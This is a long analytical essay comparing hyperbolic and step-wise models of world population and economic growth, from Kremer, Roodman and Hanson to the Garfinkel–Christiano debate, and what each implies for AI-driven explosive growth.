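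Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has never risen at an accelerating rate. Oeppen and Vaupel's *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) tracks female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year. This record rose by an almost constant three months a year, from 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to 85 in Japan in 2000, so the percentage gain shrank over time. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) finds that even these gains have slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived populations. In the United States, most of the twentieth-century rise came before 1950: life expectancy at birth was 47 in 1900, 68 in 1950 and 77 in 2000.

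The growth of scientific publishing has been close to exponential. The historian Derek de Solla Price counted scientific journals in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and found that their number had multiplied by ten every 50 years since about 1750, or doubled every 15 years. *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) estimates that the number of publications has doubled every 17 years over the long run. Neither figure measures the value of the average paper. If useful knowledge had grown at this pace, the steady growth of productivity would be hard to explain.

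The clearest acceleration is in computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus found that calculation became cheaper only slowly until around the Second World War, when the pace rose sharply. Performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since calculation by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated that the price-performance of graphics processors doubles about every two and a half years, which is still very fast but not accelerating.

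None of this has produced a matching jump in output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that desktop users have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

### Claims that change accelerates by a law

The idea that change itself speeds up is older than most of these statistics. The American historian Henry Adams set it out in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. His main evidence was his estimate that the power the world got from coal, counting both extra tonnage and better engines, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is exponential growth at a constant rate, so his coal figures show no acceleration in the growth rate, despite the chapter's title. The pace did not last, and world energy use took about forty years to double after 1900.

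Adams went further in a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and made each later phase last the square root of the one before. The electrical age would last about 17 years and the next about four, so human thought would reach its limit in 1921. He allowed that dating the mechanical age differently could move the end to about 2025.

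The inventor Ray Kurzweil revived the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), with computing in place of coal. He argued that the doubling time of computing power was getting shorter, from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by its end, and that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He also charted milestones from the origin of life to the computer, with ever shorter gaps between them.

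Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reanalysed a later version of that chart, for which Kurzweil had used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis. It runs from the formation of our galaxy to the discovery of the structure of DNA and beyond. Korotayev converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years counts as 0.01 milestones a year, and fitted this curve:

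milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The curve is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in 2029. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, while an exponential curve accounts for 28%. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev is right that it isn't.

The close fit is weaker evidence about history than it seems, because the choice of milestones may have produced it. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If someone picks milestones that each lie about half as far back as the one before (8,000 years ago, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and so on), the gaps shrink in proportion to the distance from the present. The rates then lie on a hyperbola with a constant of 2, almost the same as Korotayev's 2.054. A list with evenly thinning detail gives this result whether or not anything accelerated. It also puts the date at which the rate becomes infinite shortly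 after the last event on the list, which may be why such dates tend to fall within a few decades of when the list was made.

Korotayev replies, in effect, that independent lists agree. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his list from different sources, without knowing of Kurzweil's, and it gives 2027. This rules out copying, but two authors can share a tendency to remember the recent past in more detail. Korotayev also leaves out one of Kurzweil's other lists, noting that it has no traceable source.

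His stronger evidence is world population, which can be estimated without choosing milestones. An equation published in 1960 describes its growth with a similar hyperbola and also points to about 2027. But population left that curve long ago. Its growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

Korotayev reads 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time, rather than as the date of an explosion. Taken literally, his formula implies between four and five milestones of the same rank between 2000 and 2026, which would be hard to name with any confidence. Data on population, energy use and travel speed all support a slowdown, but one around 1970, some sixty years before the date he gets from the milestone lists.

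## The view that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) made the best-known forecast from a hyperbolic curve. It fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

### A forecast of infinite population

They started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. People can talk to each other and cooperate, and a larger group may be better at feeding itself and surviving hazards. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and the data gave them this formula:

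population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

On this curve, the yearly growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left, so it is 2% with fifty years left and 10% with ten. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7%, over a period in which population grew more than tenfold.

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni publication. But the year came from the fit, with an error range of five and a half years either way.

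Population stayed near the curve for longer than its growth rate did. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. By then the curve required growth of 3% a year, but the actual rate was 1.5%. Population had kept up only because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s.

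In early October 2026, five weeks before the date on which the formula predicts an infinite population, the world has about 8.3 billion people, and their number is growing by a little over 0.8% a year. The formula gives a current population of 1.7 trillion. Even if the predicted date is moved to 2032, the late end of its error range, population should now be growing by about 18% a year. The formula didn't account for the demographic transition.

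So the forecast failed, but growth may still have depended on the economy's size before 1960. To show that it did, we need a reason to expect this and evidence beyond a good fit to the data.

### More people, more ideas

Economists usually explain this by the fact that many people can use an idea at once. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number of farmers can copy its design. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds a model of population on this fact. It assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

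His other assumption is that the economy is Malthusian, with population adjusting at once to any rise in productivity. In the notation used above for England, where A is productivity and α the importance of land, a 1% rise in A then allows population to rise by 1/α percent. If α is one third, that is 3%. The two assumptions together give:

growth rate of technology = g × population

growth rate of population = (g / α) × population

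Here g is the inventiveness of the average person. Population growth is proportional to population, so the scale effect B equals 1.

The table shows how well this matches the population figures Kremer collected. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population | Growth a year, to the next date in his data | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
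| 1,000,000 BCE | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Between the table's first row and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate nearly 7,000-fold, while the ratio of the two varied by only a factor of seven. The table leaves out some bad periods, such as 1200 to 1400, when the Mongol invasions and the Black Death stopped growth. Kremer's regression uses every date and relates the growth rate between each pair of dates to population at the start. It gives a B of 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another that stops at 1960. Garfinkel doubts that the early figures are good enough to support any such estimate.

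Kremer argues that the population that matters for invention is that of the whole connected world, because ideas cross borders. Belgium is small but rich because it can use technology from everywhere. This is his answer to the objection that China and India had huge populations for centuries without leading the world in invention. He also accepts that people in poor, crowded countries may invent less per head, which would weaken any comparison between countries. But average income hardly changes over the centuries in a Malthusian economy, so the effect of a growing population remains.

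Charles Jones raised the harder objection that each discovery may make the next one more difficult. Kremer shows that this slows the acceleration without ending it. In his extreme case, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same effort yields ever smaller percentage gains. With α at one third, B then falls from 1 to about two thirds. Population growth still accelerates because better technology keeps increasing the number of inventors. The argument depends on this increase, so it fails once higher income stops leading to more births.

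### Regions cut off by the sea

Any two things that rise over time will appear to be related, so the population record alone can't show that larger populations caused faster progress. Kremer also compares places that had no contact. When the last Ice Age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the land mass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If population density was about the same everywhere at the start, a region with more land had more people and should have progressed faster.

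By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The connected continents of the Old World were the most advanced. The Americas had farming and large cities but no iron, and the mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer finds that regions with larger initial populations also had faster population growth.

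Comparing separate regions gives better evidence of cause and effect than the long time series, but there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had more animals and plants suited to farming, which could account for much of its lead over the Americas. Other differences are less of a problem when comparing Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, because their people had similar tools when the sea divided them, but these societies were the least like a modern economy. Roodman decided against a statistical test on separate regions because the figures for the Americas before European contact are too few and too uncertain.

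### How long until infinity

The hyperbolic equation applies to output as well as population. If y is the size of either one, then:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount added each year, and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which we can call r:

r = s × y^B

So when y rises by 1%, r rises by B percent. Because y is growing at rate r, the growth rate itself grows at rate B × r. In symbols, dr/dt = B × r². It follows that 1/r falls by exactly B every year. When 1/r reaches zero, the growth rate is infinite, and this happens after:

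years to infinity = 1 / (B × r)

With B at 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, the time left is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, which runs from 2019 to 2080. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a different output series and finds that an economy growing at 1% a year would have about 200 years left, which corresponds to a B of 0.5.

The dates this formula gives are sensitive to the growth rate used. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, which with the same B gives infinite output in about 2001. The 3.1% growth of the 1990s gives about 2054, and the 3.6% of the 2010s gives about 2066. If growth stayed at 3% forever, the predicted date would always be 61 years away.

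Roodman's model has the same B, but its median date is 2047 rather than 2080, mainly because the two calculations use different growth rates. The simple formula uses the observed rate, about 3%. Roodman's model uses the rate that his fitted curve gives for an economy of a given size. With his estimate of s, that rate is about 7.1% for output in 2019, when actual growth was 2.9%. At 7.1%, the simple formula gives 25 years instead of 61. The remaining gap of a few years comes from the random shocks and depreciation in his model, which the simple formula leaves out.

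The next table makes the same comparison for earlier periods, using Roodman's output series and his fitted values.

| Period | Growth on the fitted curve at the start | Actual growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
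| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Growth ran well above the curve from the late nineteenth century until the 1970s and has been below it since about 1980. The gap has widened because the economy kept getting larger while its growth rate stayed about the same. A median date of 2047 therefore depends on growth immediately jumping back to more than twice its present rate. Anyone who thinks the slower growth of the last forty years will continue for a while should expect a later date, even if they accept the hyperbola.

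### How Roodman built his output series

Roodman finished his study in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. He studies output instead of population because he thinks output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so he estimates it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person.

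Roodman takes population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who drew on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For later dates he mostly uses Maddison's figures. His income figures also come from Maddison, but before 1500 they cover only the years 1 and 1000. Income in 10,000 BCE is assumed to be $400, and Roodman fills the gaps between these dates by supposing that income rose in step with population.

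| Year | Population | Income per person | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 (assumed) | $1.6 billion |
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | $404 (filled in) | $2.0 billion |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | $444 (filled in) | $22 billion |
| 1 CE | 168 million | $467 (Maddison) | $78 billion |
| 1500 | 438 million | $625 (Maddison) | $274 billion |

In Roodman's series, population rises 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rises only 17%. For that period, the output series is therefore mostly a population series and adds little to Kremer's data. The method for filling gaps also gives wrong results when population and income per person move in opposite directions. After the Black Death, workers in England earned far more than before, but world income per person in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

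Other long series provide little check because they share the same sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for data before 1500. Kremer also used McEvedy and Jones, and DeLong (1998) took his population figures from Kremer. Roodman finds that published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but he attributes this agreement to authors copying and adjusting each other's numbers.

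DeLong estimated early incomes differently, by inferring them from population growth. In data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, he found that each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. Roodman doubts that this relationship held in the Malthusian economy, because the data come from a time when countries were leaving it. Maddison's later estimates support Roodman's doubts. They show average income falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, while DeLong's method has it rising by more than a fifth.

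Roodman tests how much such errors matter. When he lowers or raises all the figures together, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest, B stays between 0.49 and 0.62 and the median date between 2043 and 2050. With both series ending in 2000, replacing his data with DeLong's lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52. These results suggest that errors that all go in one direction have a limited effect. They are weaker evidence on whether growth before 1500 rose gradually or in jumps, because the two output series rest on the same population estimates.

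In the test with DeLong's data, which used figures up to 2000, DeLong's series gave a median date of 2022 and Roodman's own series gave 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data to Roodman's series delayed its median date by sixteen years, to 2047.

### Putting chance inside the growth process

Kremer's regression treats each departure from the curve as a separate error. But if growth depends on size, a shock has lasting effects. A plague leaves fewer people to have ideas, which slows growth for generations, and an early invention of the wheel could bring forward everything that followed. Roodman therefore adds a small random shock at every moment and lets its effects carry forward:

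dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic equation again, with Y for output. The second allows for depreciation, such as lost knowledge, and the estimated δ is close to zero. In the last term, dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down, and the expression in front of it sets its size. Roodman chose this expression partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may overstate or understate the role of chance in history.

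This approach also handles unevenly spaced data. Roodman's first two observations are 5,000 years apart and his last two only nine, and many more shocks can build up over the longer gap. He compared his method with Kremer's on simulated histories whose true B he knew. His estimates were typically off by 0.05, and those from Kremer's method by 0.14. But he generated the histories with his own model, which gave his method an advantage.

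### What the fit shows

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means that each doubling of the world economy has raised its growth rate by a little under half. The same method applied to population gives 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate.

The estimate of B is eleven standard errors above zero, and a separate test also rejects exponential growth. But hardly anyone believes the growth rate has been constant since 10,000 BCE. B would also be well above zero if the growth rate had been constant within two or three periods and jumped between them, because growth would still be faster when the economy was larger. The estimate is strong evidence that growth has risen with the economy's size over the long run, but not that it rose smoothly.

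The case for a smooth curve rests on how closely it fits the data. When Roodman simulates 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Staying in that range is a weaker test than it sounds, because the simulated histories vary enormously. In a smaller set of twenty, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one history and is still finite in others at 5000 CE.

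Roodman also runs a stricter test, fitting the model only to data up to a given date and then simulating the next step. From data up to 1700, the model produces a range of possible outputs for 1820, and the actual figure of $741 billion is at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, the chance of three such results in a row would be about one in a thousand. The four figures since 1990 are all low in the model's predicted ranges. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

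These misses occur in the best-measured part of the record, where the competing views of growth differ most. They make it hard to treat the Industrial Revolution as an ordinary fluctuation around the curve, though they don't refute a link between size and growth.

The model does much worse when fitted to world income per person. It gives a B of 1.7, and the median simulated history reaches infinity around 6800 BCE. A single equation of this kind can't produce thousands of years of flat living standards followed by a sudden rise. Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, fitted a similar hyperbola without random shocks to eight centuries of income per person in three countries. Their curves reach infinity in 2026 for the UK, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden. Sweden had no such surge in income in 2023, and the UK shows no sign of one this year.

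### What a prediction of infinity means

Taken literally, Roodman's model gives only about a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never reaches infinity. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He thinks the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up, such as the time new ideas take to spread. Adding delays would prevent infinite output, but output could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen.

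Roodman thinks the prediction is more than an accident of curve fitting because standard economic theory leads to something similar. The usual growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman asks what happens if output feeds back into every input.

His simplest example has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Output rises from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation,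 and the growth rate keeps rising in later generations.

The same kind of economy can decay if it has different starting values, and it grows steadily only in special cases. Roodman calls the human economy unstable in this sense, because small differences grow if everything feeds back into everything else.

The instability can also turn growth into collapse. In another simulation, he adds a slowly renewing stock of natural resources that production uses up. Output takes off as before, but the boom then destroys the resources and output falls to nearly zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, since the simulated people never change their behaviour as resources run out. Still, the simulation shows that a model can account for past acceleration without predicting infinite output.

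The possibility of collapse has much weaker support than the acceleration, because it comes from a simulation with numbers that Roodman chose for illustration. The model he fitted to history gives almost no chance of any outcome except explosion. His broader conclusion, that growth might soar, crash or do some of each, is more believable than infinite output in 2047 but much harder to test. He also allows that the steady growth of recent decades could be permanent, or a pause of about a century.

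## The view that history consists of a few separate growth eras

World output grew faster than Roodman's fitted curve for most of the century before 1980, and has grown more slowly than the curve since. This is roughly what we would expect if industrialisation moved the economy to a new, faster growth rate that then held steady. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built the best-known formal model of this kind, with eras of hunting, farming and industry. He revised his paper on the model several times, and the numbers below come from the May 2000 version unless otherwise noted.

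### How adding exponentials produces an acceleration

Suppose an economy has an old sector that produces 99 and never grows, and a new sector that produces 1 and doubles every ten years. Total output rises by 1% in the first decade. In the seventh decade, the new sector grows from 64 to 128, which raises total output from 163 to 227, or by 39%. The economy's growth rate has risen although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

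Hanson's first model adds together four terms, each growing exponentially from the start. The slower-growing terms start large and the faster-growing ones start tiny, so each becomes the largest in turn. He thinks most fast-growing activities slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them, but that very rarely one changes the whole economy, which then grows at that activity's rate.

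| Era | Doubling time, four-term sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Becomes the largest term (sum; preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE in both |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 BCE; 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | 1730; – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903; 2020 |

The four-term sum fits 54 estimates of world output with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

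Data for the hunting era are very sparse. Hanson used DeLong's output series but replaced its oldest figures with two newer population estimates, of 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Between those dates, the population doubled about every 220,000 years. From 750,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE, when there were perhaps 4 million people, it doubled about every 250,000 years. The two rates are similar, but they are the only ones for a period that makes up more than 99% of the time in the model.

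The unnamed era with a doubling time of 58 years is awkward, because Hanson can't identify it with anything in history. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too quickly from farming to industry. His preferred model drops it and combines the remaining terms with a more flexible formula:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old era's output, y is the new era's, and a sets the speed of the transition. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. A larger a makes the transition faster, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry, and the average error falls slightly, to 1.7%. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming replaced hunting, because both needed the same land and workers, while industry and farming helped each other.

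An a of 0.094 makes the industrial transition very slow. With these values, growth covers the middle 80% of the distance from the farming rate to the industrial rate between about 1800 and 2230. The same part of the farming transition takes about 2,400 years, but it is far more abrupt by the standards of the time, because output growing at the hunting rate would have risen by less than 1% over that period. Hanson's preferred model therefore describes a long, gradual acceleration over the centuries with the best data. It differs from a hyperbola mostly in its path before 1500 and in its growth rate, which eventually levels off at about 12% a year.

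Growth since 2000 can test both versions, because Hanson had no data for that period. Growth should be about half its final rate at the midpoint of the transition, around 2020, so the preferred model implies that output doubled in about 13 years after 2000. By Roodman's figures, it doubled between 2000 and 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because DeLong's preferred series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods and shows output rising 37-fold in the twentieth century, against about 16-fold in the more usual figures. A similar allowance would shorten the recent doubling to about 15 years. That matches the four-term sum but is slower than the preferred model implies, and there is no sign that growth is rising towards a rate that would double output every 6.3 years.

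### A next era that doubles in weeks

Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much growth speeds up and in how much the economy grows before the new era arrives. In his preferred model, growth was about 250 times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, and about 140 times faster in the industrial era than in the farming era. He also compares the hunting era with the evolution of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Growth in the hunting era was about 150 times faster than that. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks.

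World output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era and 7.6 times in the farming era. It had already doubled 9.2 times in the industrial era by 2000, so on this count the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson reports this problem, and gets later dates by counting only the growth of the industrial term after it becomes the largest, in 2020.

Forecasts for the next era also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (June 1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years.

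| Basis | Next doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years | Within about 50 years |
| Four-term sum, May 2000 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| Preferred model, counting all growth in output | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| Preferred model, counting only the industrial term after 2020 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
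| December 2000 | Days | Within a century |

Two models that fit history almost equally well give next doubling times that differ by a factor of up to 160, so the three estimates in weeks are less certain than they look. The estimates also depend on the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson uses the observed 15 years and calls industry about sixty times faster than farming. Another sixtyfold jump would give a doubling time of three months. The later dates depend on the 6.3 years too. The 2067 date allows for seven and a half doublings after 2020, which would last until about 2170 if each took twenty years.

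Hanson tested his method by refitting both models to data ending in 1900. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the next century, very close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The preferred model predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It did recover almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years, and Hanson concludes that his growth rates are more reliable than his dates. The test is decent evidence that the models can describe an era already under way, but it provides little evidence about whether they can forecast one that hasn't begun. Testing that would require fitting a model to data ending in, say, 1400 and checking whether it predicted the industrial era.

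Hanson's explanation for the eras also ties them to the size of the economy. He suggests that a new era may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one. In both cases, growth jumps when the economy is large enough. Roodman points out that if the pattern continued, each era would be so much shorter than the last that the total time for all of them would be finite, so growth in regular steps would also reach infinity in a finite time. The scale effect implied by Hanson's eras is even stronger than Roodman's. In Hanson's preferred model, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times over the 8.9 doublings of output in the hunting era, which corresponds to a B of about 0.9.

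### What the record before 1500 can show

Hanson's model and the hyperbola both depend on estimates of ancient population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examined the sources of those estimates and the other available evidence. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

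Errors in these figures can easily create or remove an apparent acceleration. In the population figures Roodman uses, growth averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If 250 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, both rates would be about 0.04%, and the acceleration would disappear. Christiano, who defends the curve, accepts that an error of this size is quite possible and that the period up to 1500 therefore offers little support for continuous acceleration.

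Garfinkel also ran a regression on the population data up to 1700. It gave a scale effect between −0.2 and 0.5, so the data are compatible with both constant growth and a scale effect only slightly below Roodman's. This makes them a poor basis for rejecting either view, even before allowing for errors in the figures.

Archaeologists make separate, rough estimates of a region's past population by radiocarbon-dating charcoal, seeds and bones and counting the finds from each period. Garfinkel found that several of these regional records show population surging within a particular millennium, which archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming there. This looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth rise, but jumps at different times in different regions could still add up to a fairly gradual rise in world population.

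Christiano distrusts the radiocarbon counts because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, which could look like a change in population. He also notes that the supposed turning point differs by region, and that people in some places had farmed for a long time before it. If researchers call farming "intensive" only once the population takes off, the link between intensive farming and population growth is circular. Garfinkel shares some of this worry and gives about a one-in-three chance that the counts are useless for choosing between the two views.

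The same kind of evidence also casts doubt on Hanson's farming era. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. If that is right, something other than farming must have sped up growth after the Ice Age, such as a warmer climate. Growth could still have accelerated around then, but "farming" would be the wrong name for the era, and farmers outcompeting hunters for land would not explain the acceleration.

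### The dispute over curve or steps

Garfinkel thinks growth before industrialisation may have followed no neat pattern. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks it most likely that growth was irregular within each era, with a rough upper limit on how fast economies could grow. Foragers could not build up much capital because they moved around. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep more animals, but their energy came from plants and muscles, and news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Industrial economies escaped those limits and began to organise research.

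Garfinkel recalls an account by the economic historian Robert Allen that connects these changes. Expanding trade raised wages in England, and high wages made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines. Cheap coal made the machines affordable to run, and their success then made organised research profitable. In this account, growth passed a tipping point, which need not happen again.

Christiano objects that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump less likely, because their combined effect would be gradual unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, and that some of them probably caused others. The English evidence on timing somewhat favours Christiano, since productivity began to rise about two centuries before steam power mattered much. Garfinkel can accept an early start, because he thinks the transition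 lasted several centuries. He adds that potatoes and maize from the Americas raised Old World populations after 1500, a one-off event that makes the shape of the curve in those centuries harder to interpret.

Part of the argument is about how to compare a simple theory with a flexible one. A hyperbola needs at most three adjustable numbers, while each of Hanson's models needs eight. His four-term sum, for instance, needs a size and a growth rate for each term. A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better. Christiano adds that even someone who thinks steps and curves are equally likely in general must spread the probability of steps across all the possible dates and sizes of the jumps, so any particular set of steps starts with a low probability.

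The 54 observations are far from independent. Many of the early ones come from the same few sources, and Hanson notes that his model leaves out fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. When output lies above his fitted line at one date, it therefore tends to lie above it at the next, so the effective number of observations is much smaller than 54. A fall in the average error from 10% to 1.7% would easily justify five extra numbers if all 54 observations were independent. Here the extra numbers may still be worth having, but the average errors can't show it.

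In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman traced this problem to step models that don't specify an error process. Any curve fits any data if the gaps between them can be called errors, and he gave the Manhattan skyline as an example. A model becomes testable only when it specifies how the errors should behave. For example, a model that assumes independent errors and predicts no growth after 1950 fails if the actual figures stay above its curve decade after decade. Kremer made checks of this kind, and Roodman built a model of shocks for the same reason, but Hanson did neither.

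Garfinkel accepted Roodman's other objection, that the test should be whether B is above 0. This weakens Garfinkel's case against acceleration in general, but it doesn't make the early data more reliable. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past.

Recent growth is the clearest evidence against an uninterrupted curve. Christiano concedes that the slowdown of the last few decades is a rare outcome in Roodman's model, whereas a simple series of exponentials predicts constant growth. He also points out that Hanson's version still predicts too much growth for these decades, which the test on growth since 2000 confirms. As he argues, three exponentials with sudden switches between them also fit the period after 1500 very badly. The evidence seems to favour a rise spread over several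 centuries, followed by at least a pause. The data before 1500 are too poor to settle whether that rise continued an older trend.

### What each reading implies for AI

If growth normally speeds up with the size of the economy, the recent slowdown could end at any time. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano sketched a return to the old pattern in which world output doubles over the 20 years ending in 2025, then doubles again in 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, with the last doubling ending in 2043. He had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In his later exchange with Garfinkel, he summed up the historical evidence on whether an acceleration is approaching as "maybe, maybe not", and said this mostly makes him look at what is happening in technology.

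If growth comes in regular eras, the next one could be far faster than anything on Christiano's list. Hanson suggested that computers might cause it, because their performance had doubled every one to two years for decades and they might one day replace most human labour. He cited predictions that an ordinary desktop computer would match the raw computing ability of a human brain in the mid-2020s. Even in a relatively slow new era, with output doubling every two years, the economy would grow a millionfold in forty years, so he expected growth to reach physical limits within decades.

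Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would remain of that case if the smooth pattern turned out to be wrong. His best guess is that a replacement forecast would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century, and he cites Hanson's extrapolation in support. He admits there is no strong reason for eras to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. The separate argument from economic theory, that growth would explode if machines could do all the work, would still hold but with less historical support.

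Karnofsky's more modest claim is better supported. Growth has changed enormously before, whether gradually or in jumps, which answers the objection that explosive growth deserves extra scepticism because it would break a long record of constant growth. Even Garfinkel's one-off transition shows that growth rates can rise a great deal. But there is much weaker evidence for the regular eras that Karnofsky's "good chance" requires than for a single past acceleration. Davidson describes a cautious middle position, in which someone who distrusts every detailed model still gives some probability to explosive growth because growth has sped up in the past.

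### How much warning an acceleration would give

People would also have more warning of very fast growth under a smooth hyperbola than under a new growth era. On a hyperbola with Roodman's B, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before, so a one-year doubling would follow many years of obviously unusual growth. In Hanson's example of a new era, the growth rate is less than 0.4% above its usual value in 2040 and 6% above it in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

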